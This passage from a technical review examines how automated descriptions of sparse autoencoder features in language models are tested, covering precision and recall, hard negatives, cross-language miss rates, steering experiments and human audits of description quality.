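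The method is an improved version of Neuron to Graph. It takes up to 16 passages on which a feature fires and cuts each one down to the shortest ending that still produces at least half the original activation. It then replaces the remaining tokens one at a time with a blank. If the feature still fires, that position becomes a gap that any token can fill. Recall is measured on another 16 passages on which the feature fires.

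For one feature, the resulting patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. They were too narrow, the reverse of the "stop" problem. The method makes this likely because a program that copies fragments from 16 passages will miss any wording those passages lack, whereas a language model shown "don't stop" a few dozen times may generalise to "the word stop". Whether a description is too broad or too narrow therefore depends partly on its form. For another feature, the patterns did badly on both measures, with a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05, probably because no short sequence of tokens captures what makes that feature fire.

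### Texts written from a description

For SAE features, the closest equivalent to Huang and colleagues' precision test is "generative accuracy". A language model reads a description and writes texts that fit it, and the researchers count how often those texts make the feature fire. He, Zhao and colleagues (*SAEExplainer*, 2026) measured this at two layers in each of three models. They compared Neuronpedia's default descriptions, written by GPT-4o mini, with descriptions on the same site by two stronger models and with those from their own trained explainer, SAEExplainer.

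| Model and layer | Default | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, earlier layer | 21.0% | 40.0% | 38.9% | 46.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, later layer | 27.8% | 49.4% | 49.3% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, earlier layer | 33.9% | 55.7% | 54.5% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, later layer | 27.9% | 49.7% | 46.7% | 52.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B, earlier layer | 37.6% | 44.4% | 35.3% | 53.6% |
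| Gemma 2 27B, later layer | 16.2% | 18.8% | 18.6% | 26.6% |

Between 62% and 84% of the texts generated from the default descriptions did not activate the feature at all. This matters for reuse because generating labelled sentences from such descriptions is much the same procedure. In the two smaller models, Claude's descriptions raised the share of texts that activated the feature by between 64% and 90%, so much of the error there came from using a weaker explainer. In Gemma 2 27B, a stronger explainer made little difference.

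The default description of one feature at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B is "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A sentence about adding a button to an HTML template fits this description well but produced an activation of zero. SAEExplainer's description mentions the programming language Dart and some of its standard components. A sentence about Dart that followed this description produced an activation of 135.5, well above the feature's listed maximum of 80.6.

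Generative accuracy does not measure recall. A description that covers only a tenth of what makes a feature fire can score 100%, because the metric doesn't test the other nine tenths. The model that writes the test examples also tends to produce typical examples of a concept, and the feature may well respond differently to the unusual cases found in real text.

### Harder negatives

A researcher can also search a corpus, rather than write new texts, for close negatives, which are passages close to the feature's concept that do not make the feature fire. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) did this in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, using a measure of sentence similarity. For the "don't stop" feature, a close negative might be a sentence about a bus that will stop at the next corner. Ma and colleagues found that close negatives were better at refuting descriptions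 and exposed biases in existing methods. In their account, automated descriptions tend to be too broad and to leave out the multiple meanings that some features have.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan scored the same descriptions on both kinds of negative, which shows the size of the effect. For each of eight models, they took 100 random active features from an SAE they had trained on WikiText, a corpus of Wikipedia articles. The harder negatives were passages on which the feature did not fire but another feature with a similar direction did. The scores are AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

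| Model | Qwen describes: random | Qwen describes: harder | Mistral describes: random | Mistral describes: harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.714 | 0.672 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.723 | 0.641 | 0.704 | 0.638 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.773 | 0.668 | 0.734 | 0.665 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 | 0.791 | 0.713 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.789 | 0.670 | 0.764 | 0.673 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.783 | 0.691 |
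| Gemma 2 2B | 0.832 | 0.708 | 0.786 | 0.705 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.833 | 0.675 | 0.777 | 0.675 |

Every score fell when harder negatives replaced random ones. In Gemma 2 9B, with Qwen as the explainer, the score fell from 0.833 to 0.675, and the description lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing. On random negatives, the pairing in which Qwen describes and Mistral judges did better than the other pairing in all eight models, but on harder negatives both averaged 0.68. A team that used random negatives to choose between them would therefore have picked a pairing that is no better on average on the cases that matter most for precision.

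The fall in AUROC may reflect overly broad descriptions or mistakes by the judge, and AUROC alone cannot distinguish between them. It also does not give precision unless one knows how common such near misses are in the text being searched.

Delisle and Tan also scored the 100 features whose removal does the most damage to each model. With descriptions written by Qwen, these features averaged 0.470 in GPT-2 and 0.551 in Pythia 1.4B, even on random negatives. In these models, many of the top-ranked features help reconstruct one very large component of the activations. When Delisle and Tan removed that component before training the SAE, the top features scored 0.727 and 0.732. Choosing features by importance may therefore yield unusually poor descriptions, but the explainer also matters. With descriptions written by Mistral, the original features scored 0.665 and 0.669.

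Counterexamples are especially useful when a feature's supposed meaning is abstract. Researchers often look for "reasoning" features by comparing feature activity on texts with and without step-by-step reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, argue that this method may pick out features for verbal cues that merely accompany reasoning. They test for this by inserting the cue tokens into other text and by using a language model to help find counterexamples. If a feature fires on the cue without the reasoning, its description overstates what it detects.

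### A study with the opposite result

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) reports average precision of 0.85 and average recall of 0.64 for descriptions of features tied to a single language. The researchers searched about two million features of Llama 3.2 1B and found 540 such features, spread over 15 languages. To qualify, a feature had to fire on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in its language, and its firing rate in every other language had to be less than half of its highest rate. They described and scored these features with the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues.

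The precision figures from Huang and colleagues and from Andrylie and colleagues conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Huang and colleagues started from strings that fit the description and checked whether the neuron fired. Andrylie and colleagues started from passages where the feature did or did not fire and had a judge sort them, in a test where guessing gives 50%. If half of the passages were positive, a precision of 0.85 with a recall of 0.64 means the judge accepted roughly 11% of the negatives. As the base-rate calculation showed, that error rate would make precision very low in ordinary text for a rare feature, but precision would fall much less for a feature that fires in nearly every text of its language.

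The features are also very different in kind. An explainer that sees a few dozen passages from a narrow feature can easily miss the condition they share and write too broad a description. A language feature fires on news, small talk and legal prose alike, so the explainer is more likely to list whatever its passages happen to contain and leave out the rest. For example, the description of one feature specific to English lists conversational fragments, idioms and filler words but never mentions English. The feature's passages were all in English, so nothing in them showed that the language mattered. A judge using this description would reject a dry English sentence on which the feature fires, and recall would drop.

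Gao and colleagues' remark about good recall and poor precision is consistent with both results. It concerns the errors that OpenAI's scoring lets through, and is weak evidence of which error is more common across all features. On the available evidence, descriptions of rare, specific features tend to be too broad, and descriptions of very frequent features may tend to be too narrow. No study has yet measured both kinds of feature with the same explainer and the same negatives.

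### Faulty descriptions and unreliable features

When a feature stays at zero on a text that fits its description, the problem may be an unreliable feature rather than a wrong description. Such a feature fires on some examples of its concept but not on others that look the same. One known cause is absorption. For example, a mathematics feature does not fire on algebra because a separate algebra feature fires there instead.

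Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without using their descriptions. They showed GPT-4.1 mini 15 passages on which a feature fires and had it write ten more of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires. They sampled 10,000 of the roughly one million features in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, and kept 2,061 after excluding those that fired too rarely or did not fire reliably on shortened versions of their own examples.

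Most of the remaining features did well. But of the 1,347 whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 on the usual detection-style measure, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they failed to activate on at least half of the new texts, and 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. Human raters confirmed that the quality of the generated texts did not explain these failures. Without knowing which texts were generated, they rated 79% of those that had failed to activate a feature as "indistinguishable" from its real examples, and gave 83% of real examples the same rating.

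In early trials, the researchers gave the writing model an automated description along with the passages. The resulting texts made the features fire less often. After reading samples, the researchers attributed this to descriptions that were too general and imprecise. A description can thus make results worse even when the person or model using it also has good examples.

Compared with the table from He and colleagues, these results suggest that descriptions cause more of the failures than features do. Most of the features that Tian and colleagues tested fired reliably on texts modelled on their examples, but texts written from default descriptions usually failed. The comparison is rough because the models, SAEs and filters differ. Filtering removed about four fifths of the sampled features, including the rare ones, which may be less reliable. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew wider,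 so larger dictionaries have more of both problems.

A controlled test across languages shows how the two kinds of failure can overlap. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) relied on the fact that Serbian uses both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. A program can convert one into the other without loss, so the script changes while the language, wording and meaning stay the same. Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, added a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence for each, for a total of 3,600 texts, and had native speakers check the paraphrases.

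Karne used Gemma 3 27B with SAEs of 16,384 features, and measured the overlap between two texts as the number of features that fired on both divided by the number that fired on at least one. English sentences and their Russian paraphrases had an average overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. When only the script of a Serbian sentence changed, the overlap was 0.73. So some features do respond to meaning across languages.

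Karne then selected features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose Neuronpedia descriptions were about content, such as "political leaders" or "diseases and conditions". For each such pair of a feature $i$ and a sentence $s$, in the pool $P$, the test was whether the feature also fired on another version $c$ of the sentence:

$$\text{miss rate}(c) = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (i,s) \in P \text{ for which } i \text{ is silent on } s_c}{|P|}.$$

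| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

Rewording alone stopped features from firing in 7% to 15% of cases in English. In Serbian the miss rate was higher at every layer, and at layer 53 it averaged about four times the English rate. The miss rates for Serbian Latin and Serbian Cyrillic were almost equal at layer 16 but diverged with depth, reaching a ratio of 1.35 at layer 53. One feature described as "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic.

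Some of the gap between English and Serbian comes from how the features were selected. Every feature in the pool had already fired on the English original and a Russian paraphrase, so it was more likely to fire on other English and Russian versions. Karne therefore treats the Serbian figures as upper bounds. This bias does not affect the comparison between the two scripts, because neither was used in the selection. Karne also recorded activity only on the last token of each sentence, so a feature that fired only earlier in the sentence counts as a miss, and a monitor that checks every token might miss less.

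The evidence suggests that the misses come from the features rather than their descriptions. The ratio between the scripts at layer 53 was nearly the same with descriptions by Claude Sonnet (1.35) and by Gemini Flash Lite (1.36). Including the features whose descriptions were not about content made no detectable difference either. The wording of a description affects the calculation only by determining which features are in the pool, and nobody checks whether a given sentence fits a description, for example whether it is about political leaders.

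The description still misleads readers because it doesn't say which texts the feature works on. "Political leaders" would be a better description if it added that the feature is less reliable in Serbian Cyrillic. This wouldn't make the feature any better at finding Serbian texts about politicians, but users would know not to rely on it for that. Karne suggests showing explainers examples from several languages and having pipelines flag features that respond differently to equivalent texts. According to figures Karne cites, Serbian pages make up less than 0.3% of a large web crawl, so a feature's strongest examples will seldom reveal the problem.

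### Explainers that test their own descriptions

An explainer that sees only passages where the feature fires cannot detect that its description is too broad. EleutherAI tried having the explainer reason in steps, listing the important tokens, the patterns among them and the tokens the feature promotes before writing a description. This may improve the first description, but the explainer still sees no passages that fit the description where the feature doesn't fire.

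In *SAGE* (2025), the explainer studies the firing passages and writes several hypotheses based on them, and it has to include negative as well as positive cases. After testing the hypotheses, it reviews the results for gaps and contradictions and decides whether it needs more tests before it writes a final description. For the "don't stop" feature, one sentence about a bus stop would rule out "the word stop". Each feature requires a series of model calls and activation checks instead of one request to the explainer.

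Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi use an explainer that refines a description over several rounds, organised as a tree, and writes it as a list of components instead of a single phrase. A feature with two unrelated meanings can then have a component for each, rather than one phrase broad enough to cover both. They report that both the revision and the list format improved the descriptions.

SAEExplainer moves the testing into training. The explainer writes several candidate descriptions of a feature, and another model writes a set of texts $T_e$ from each candidate $e$. The candidate's score is the strongest activation that any of its texts produces:

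$$s(e) = \max_{t \in T_e} a_t.$$

Training then pushes the explainer towards the highest-scoring candidate and away from a plausible one that scored clearly lower. After two rounds of this, texts written from its descriptions made features fire between 2.7 and 9.3 percentage points more often than texts from the best alternative in the table above. The compute-intensive testing happens only during training, so the trained explainer can describe a new feature in a single answer.

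That gain was measured on new features, but with a test that closely resembles the training reward. The reward also does not encourage recall. Only one text has to activate the feature strongly, so a description of a single reliable trigger scores as high as a complete one. This may not matter for generating sentences that activate a feature. But if the descriptions are used to explain what a firing means, training on this reward could replace descriptions that are too broad with ones that are too narrow.

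Some failures cannot be found by testing descriptions on input text. The LessWrong post *automating interpretability with agents 2* compares 50 descriptions from Delphi, EleutherAI's pipeline, with human ones and judges 19 inadequate. Seven lacked sensitivity, three were unclear or too wordy, and two were factually wrong. (The post cites Tian and colleagues as finding that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity, but they counted only 82 of 1,347.) The other seven were for features that seemed best described by what they make the model write, and the descriptions did not identify them as such. More firing passages or closer negatives would not have fixed those seven, because the missing information is in the model's output.

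## Tests that change a feature and watch the output

Tests on input text examine only a feature's encoder, but steering uses its decoder. A description can therefore fit every passage that activates the feature and still mislead someone about what amplifying it will do.

The text that activates a feature can differ in meaning from the words the feature promotes, because a language model uses what it has read to predict what comes next, and the most useful prediction may be a quite different kind of word. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and promotes the concept of war. This helps the model write "trade war" or "bidding war". But a user who found the feature by searching for "business competition" and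 amplified it would get text about war.

### Steering on open-ended prompts

To test whether a description predicts a feature's effect, a researcher needs prompts that do not suggest a topic of their own. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used three, such as "I think". Their test has four steps:

1. Hold the feature's activation at a fixed value on every token, and let the model write up to 25 tokens after each prompt.
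2. Repeat this at four strengths, two positive and two negative, which gives 12 texts.
3. Produce 12 texts in the same way for each of two other features, picked at random.
4. Show a judge the description and the three sets of texts, and ask which set matches.

The description passes if the judge picks the right set. Guessing succeeds a third of the time.

Like Paulo and colleagues, the researchers matched strengths by how far each feature shifts the model's next-token probabilities. They measured the shift with the KL divergence,

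$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

which compares two sets of probabilities over the tokens $v$, here with and without steering, and is zero when they are identical. They aimed for values of 0.25 and 0.5. Doubling the targets gave similar results on 800 features, but more of the text was degenerate.

They compared ordinary input-side descriptions, mostly from Neuronpedia, with two output-side kinds. The first, VocabProj, needs no text at all. It takes the feature's column $v_f$ and applies the model's own last step, which turns activations into a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary:

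$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v_f).$$

LayerNorm rescales the vector, and $W_U$ is the matrix that produces the logits. An explainer then writes a description from the tokens with the 50 highest and 50 lowest values in $w$. The second kind, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 random passages with and without the feature amplified. It then gives the explainer the tokens whose logits changed most.

For SAE features in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream (the running total of activations passed from layer to layer), the judge picked the right set for 49.2% of input-side descriptions, 56.5% of VocabProj descriptions and 54.9% of TokenChange descriptions (each ±2.2 points). Assuming the judge guessed at random whenever it didn't recognise the right set, it recognised the set for about 24% of features with input-side descriptions and 35% with VocabProj descriptions. Output-side descriptions therefore did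 better, but they still failed for most features. Some of those failures probably come from the test itself, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call fairly noisy. For instance, half of the texts come from negative strengths, so they show the effect of pushing the feature in the opposite direction.

The 49.2% reflects more than the difference between what activates a feature and how the feature affects the output, because many of the input-side descriptions also described the input poorly. In a check on 1,080 features from three models, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences to fit each Neuronpedia description and five on unrelated subjects. The fitting sentences produced a higher average activation than the unrelated ones for only 46% of the features.

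Giving the explainer both firing passages and VocabProj tokens improved results on the input and output tests. For the Gemma features, the pass rate on this input test was 67% with both, compared with about 57% with firing passages alone. According to *automating interpretability with agents 2*, EleutherAI's Delphi pipeline does not use the tokens that a feature promotes.

Output-side methods can also describe features that never activate on the chosen corpus. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such features from Gemma 2 2B and built 1,600 prompts for each from its output-side tokens and descriptions. In the residual stream, 62% of the features activated on at least one of their prompts, compared with only 9% in the MLP, a component inside each layer. Most of the successful prompts were just the marker that opens every text followed by a single token. Because each feature was tested on so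 many prompts, a brief activation is only weak evidence that the output-side description also matches what the feature detects.

### Comparing the two ends of a feature

An input-side description may fail to predict a feature's effect because it is wrong, or because it correctly describes what activates the feature but not how the feature changes the output. Telling these cases apart requires good descriptions of both. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent called DAFI to produce these descriptions. For each feature, it writes an input-side description, an output-side description and a "functional" one that links the two. It then tests them and revises any that fail, for up to ten rounds.

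The input score combines two shares. $\mathrm{Act}$ is the share of texts written to fit the description that activate the feature, and $\mathrm{Bnd}$ is the share of near misses that leave it inactive. The score is their harmonic mean:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Act}\,\mathrm{Bnd}}{\mathrm{Act}+\mathrm{Bnd}}.$$

"The word stop" would do badly here as a description of the "don't stop" feature.

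For the output score, DAFI amplifies the feature and records the change $\Delta(v)$ in each token's logit. It keeps up to 30 tokens that rose most, $T^+$, and 30 that fell most, $T^-$. A judge sets $a_v = 1$ for every token that fits the output-side description and $a_v = 0$ for the rest. Then

$$S_{\text{out}} = \frac{\sum_{v \in T^+} a_v\,\Delta(v) \;-\; \sum_{v \in T^-} a_v\,|\Delta(v)|}{\sum_{v \in T^+} \Delta(v)}.$$

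Suppose a feature raises "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "the" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 2. The description "affectionate words" covers 5 of the 6 points of increase, so it scores 0.83. "Words for an animal's character" also covers "fierce", so it loses 2 points and scores 0.5. The test subtracts decreases to keep a vague description from scoring well by covering everything.

For the functional score, a judge rates from 1 to 5 how well the evidence supports the proposed link. A feature needs at least 0.8 on both parts of the input score, 0.5 on the output score and 4 on the functional score to pass. Liu and colleagues ran DAFI on 250 features from five layers of Gemma 2 2B. Only 20 passed all three tests at first, but 200 did after revision.

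On 100 of these features, DAFI's output-side descriptions averaged 0.67 and TokenChange descriptions averaged 0.28. But DAFI could use the score to revise its descriptions, and its first attempts averaged only 0.33 across all 250 features. A good output-side description apparently requires revision after the first pass over the promoted tokens.

Both the input-side and output-side descriptions passed for 215 of the 250 features. Liu and colleagues used a language model to sort these features by how their input and output sides relate, then reviewed the results themselves.

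| Relation between the ends | Share of the 215 | Example: fires on | Example: promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 29.3% | construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
| Different but related concepts ("Shift") | 63.7% | tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| No established link ("Break") | 7.0% | "progress" and related forms | "whilst", "enquiry" |

In total, the ends differed for 70.7% of the features. Amplifying the tourism feature produces names of holiday destinations, which may be close enough for steering, but amplifying the "progress" feature produces British English.

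The 70.7% applies only to the 215 features that passed both tests. The other 35 lacked an adequate description at one end or the other, so their ends could not be compared. The figure also depends on how strictly one defines "the same concept". Under the classifier's instructions, a shared topic was not enough, so a feature that fires on legal citations and promotes "Code", "amended" and "statutes" counts as a shift. Most people steering towards legal language would be happy with that feature, but the same label covers one that fires on "alone" and promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel", which would be less satisfactory for steering. Two of the researchers independently labelled 40 features and agreed on the relation for only 70%.

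Gur-Arieh and colleagues had earlier made a similar comparison by hand, on 100 features whose descriptions passed both of their tests. They judged the input-side and output-side descriptions similar for 41% of the features. The output-side description was more general for 23%, the two combined into a fuller meaning for another 23%, and they had no clear relation for 13%. The categories don't line up exactly with DAFI's, but in both samples the two descriptions matched for fewer than half of the features and were unrelated for a small minority. The typical risk of steering by an input-side description is therefore a related but different effect.

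DAFI measures effects in passages where the feature already fires, which suits its aim of explaining what a feature does during normal use. But steering usually amplifies a feature where it would otherwise be inactive. The tourism feature may well promote "Kauai" after a sentence about travel and do something else after "I think".

The published descriptions do not always make clear whether they cover the text a feature fires on or the tokens it promotes. Some of Neuronpedia's explainers are given both and produce one phrase for both. One example is "Game balance and nerfs" (a nerf is a change that weakens something in a game). According to DAFI, the feature fires on game mechanics in general and promotes "balance" and "nerf". The phrase is a reasonable guide for steering but too narrow for detection.

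### The same feature at different strengths

A description may also predict a feature's effect at one steering strength but not at another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that the usual check tests only one combination of strength and what the researcher adds to the activations, which can be one feature, several features together, or a random direction for comparison.

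Their clearest example is a feature in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. Its top examples suggested a description like "AI self-disclaimer", for answers that begin by pointing out that the speaker is an AI. The researchers asked the model open questions, such as what fascinates it, and 97.2% of the unsteered answers contained a disclaimer. When they suppressed the feature at a strength of −200, this fell to 61.1%, and the share of answers written in a collective "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%. The text was still fluent, with 98% of its usual variety of words. The description predicted the drop in disclaimers but not the shift to "we".

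In Qwen3 1.7B, the results for a feature with the same description contradict that description more directly. Amplifying a disclaimer feature should produce more disclaimers, or at least no fewer. For each strength, the table gives the results from 96 answers to questions such as "Are you sentient?".

| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
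| Answers flagged as broken by a standard check | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |

At +500 the model mostly replaced the disclaimers with reflections on contemplation and introspection, but the text was worse than the second row suggests. The standard check looks for very short answers, a word repeated at least six times in a row and long runs of one character, so it misses recycled phrases. A stricter check requires varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word sequence. Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 passed it, compared with 89 without steering. This weakens the Qwen case, because most of the text breaks down along with the description. The Gemma case has a different weakness, since its text is fluent but the description is only incomplete.

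It is unclear how common such features are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 Qwen features with a rule fixed in advance. The rule flagged one, which they rejected after reading the outputs. This is weak evidence of how common the features are, because Qwen's text usually degenerates before its style changes, and the rule did not even flag the disclaimer feature. The descriptions were also based on the researchers' own collection of model answers, so an explainer with access to a broad corpus might have seen the second pattern and mentioned it.

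Some features do respond as hoped. For one described as "humans creating art", the share of answers containing words from a set related to philosophy and experience rose from 0% at a steering strength of −1000 to 50% without steering and 98.6% at +500. Users can check whether a feature responds this way by trying several strengths and reading the output.

### Whether interpretability scores predict steering

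Checking every feature this way takes work, so it would help if the usual scores indicated which features steer well. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether whole SAEs with higher interpretability scores steer better. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, covering five designs and six sparsity levels, and scored each SAE by the average detection accuracy of its features' descriptions.

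For the steering score, they amplified features while the model followed ordinary instructions. A judge rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept ($C$), followed the instruction ($I$) and was fluent ($F$), and the score was the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}.$$

A zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero, so a feature gets no credit for inserting its concept into nonsense.

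They compared the two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$. Leaving ties aside, this is the share of pairs of SAEs that both scores put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. The result was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419. This means the SAE with the higher interpretability score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The relation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and close to zero or negative for the least sparse, but those estimates are very uncertain because there were only 15 SAEs at each level.

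Wang and colleagues then looked for a better way to choose features, and used one that ignores descriptions altogether. It measures how much amplifying a feature changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. If $p$ holds the next-token probabilities and $\mathcal{I}_k$ the $k$ most likely tokens, then

$$C_k(p) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{I}_k} \log p_j, \qquad \Delta C_k = C_k(p_{\text{amplified}}) - C_k(p_{\text{plain}}).$$

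Features with a large $\Delta C_k$ in either direction have a strong effect on the output. Keeping only these features at least doubled the average steering score in all three models, for example from 0.133 to 0.328 in Gemma 2 2B. It also worked better than filtering by the output score that Arad and colleagues had proposed for the same purpose. Part of the gain may be luck, because the researchers tried several subsets for each SAE and kept the one that steered best. Even with filtering, the scores remained low on a scale that goes up to 2.

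The paper also makes a stronger claim, that interpretability and steering are unrelated among the features that steer best. Its evidence is a correlation of −0.07 between an SAE's interpretability score and the percentage by which selection improved its steering. But an SAE that steers badly before selection has more room for a large percentage gain, so interpretability could be uncorrelated with the gain and still be positively correlated with the final score, which is what matters to someone who wants to steer. The 0.298 result is more useful, although it compares averages over whole SAEs and doesn't show whether a well-described feature steers better than a badly described one in the same SAE.

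Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, score individual features on both activation and steering. An AI agent receives a concept, such as text in Portuguese, and has to find the best feature for it among 131,072 in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. It can write its own test texts and see which features fire on them, but the search interface gives it no way to try steering. The benchmark then measures how prominently the chosen feature fires on the concept, how well it separates the concept from hard negatives and unrelated text, and how well it steers. The steering score is

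$$25 \times \max(0,\ R_{\text{feature}} - R_{\text{control}}),$$

where $R_{\text{feature}}$ is a judge's average rating, from 0 to 4, of how much the concept appears in the model's answers when the feature is amplified. $R_{\text{control}}$ is the same rating without steering or with a random direction of the same size, whichever is higher.

Across 20 concepts, the best agent scored 92.9 for separating texts, close to the 98.9 of reference features that experts had chosen. The agents' best steering score was 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the reference features. Choosing features by what makes them fire therefore worked much better for detection than for steering. The comparison with the experts is uneven, however, because some reference features came from public steering presets and were already known to steer, and because the benchmark set the strength for the agents' features by a different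 procedure.

### What interventions cannot show

A large enough change takes the model outside its normal range, and the result may then depend more on the size of the change than on the feature. In Qwen3 1.7B, the activation vector at the steered layer has an average length of about 840 on the tokens the model writes, so steering at a strength of 1,000 adds a vector longer than the original. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that steering at this strength reduced the variety of words in the text by about a third, even in random directions.

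These tests need a control that makes an equally large change in a random direction. In one experiment, suppressing three features together made Qwen write recipes with invented codes in place of ingredients. A pattern of this kind appeared in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when random directions distorted the activations by about the same amount. The damage therefore depended on the direction of the change as well as its size.

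The same experiment shows why a lack of effect is hard to interpret. Suppressing any one of the three features at the same strength setting left the recipes intact. The other two may have compensated, in which case testing one feature alone would wrongly suggest that it does nothing. Suppressing all three may also have had more effect because it makes a bigger change. In Llama 3.1 8B, suppressing one feature hard enough to match the combined change did similar damage.

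Amplification also shows what a feature can make the model do, which may differ from what the model normally uses it for. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that changing one feature often affects several behaviours, the same change can have different effects on similar inputs, and many features can influence the same behaviour. If amplifying a feature produces more place names, "promotes place names" may be a fair description, but it might fit dozens of other features equally well. Huang and colleagues' swaps replace a neuron's value with one it takes on another real prompt, which is closer to normal use but requires a task with a known right answer.

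Finally, a person or a model has to interpret the changed output, and judges can disagree. In DAFI's case, a second judge disagreed with the first on whether the output-side description passed for about 13% of the descriptions it re-scored. The test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues only requires the judge to tell a feature's texts from those of two random features. For a feature that promotes holiday destinations, "place names" would usually be enough to pick the right set, even though it would be a poor guide for someone who wanted the model to write about Birmingham. Random features make this test easy, just as random passages make easy negatives. Using features with similar directions instead would make it harder and show whether an output-side description is too broad.

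## Human audits of descriptions

In nearly all the tests described so far, a language model is the judge, and it may make the same mistakes as the explainer. People can instead read each description next to the text that activates the feature and count the wrong descriptions. The published human audits are small, and several rate features rather than descriptions.

### What an audit needs

An audit estimates what share of a large collection of descriptions is wrong, so the sample has to be random. If researchers audit only features that failed a test or appear in a figure, the error rate applies only to features like those. Li and colleagues' audit of 100 failed predictions, for example, can show why an explainer fails but not how often. *BehaviorBox* (2025) corrected descriptions by hand, which improves one dataset but gives no error rate for others.

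Even a random sample leaves a wide margin. Suppose raters find 20 wrong descriptions in a random sample of 100. With $\hat p = 0.2$, $n = 100$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% interval (in Wilson's version, which works well for small samples) is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}} = \frac{0.219 \pm 0.081}{1.038},$$

or about 13% to 29%. The size of the dictionary hardly matters: the interval is practically the same for 16,000 features and for 16 million. A sample of 400 with the same error rate would narrow it to between 16% and 24%. Rare errors are harder to pin down. A type of error that turns up three times in 100 could affect anywhere from 1% to 8% of descriptions. For the LessWrong comparison that judged 19 of 50 Delphi descriptions inadequate, the interval would be 26% to 52%, even if the 50 were a random sample.

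These intervals don't account for raters' mistakes. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) paid crowd workers to say whether images showed clear concepts such as a lizard, and about 13% of the answers were wrong. If raters misjudged both correct and wrong descriptions at that rate, a collection with 10% wrong descriptions would seem to have about 20%. Of every 100 descriptions, raters would reject 8.7 of the 10 wrong ones and 11.7 of the 90 correct ones.

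Raters therefore need written definitions of each error. Without them, one rater may reject "the word stop" for the "don't stop" feature while another accepts it as close enough. They should also decide before they see the description's score or anyone else's verdict. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Two raters who each accept 90% of descriptions at random will agree on 82% of them, but their kappa will be zero.

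The human check of DAFI, the agent that describes both a feature's input and its output, met most of these conditions on a small scale. Two researchers rated 40 features without seeing the system's scores or each other's answers. Liu and colleagues report that the two agreed in 92.5% of cases on whether the proposed link between input and output was plausible, with a kappa of 0.83. Kappa fell to 0.58 when they named the kind of relation. DAFI's plausibility judgments matched one rater's on 38 features and the other's on 37. This supports those judgments, but the raters did not check whether the published descriptions of these features were correct.

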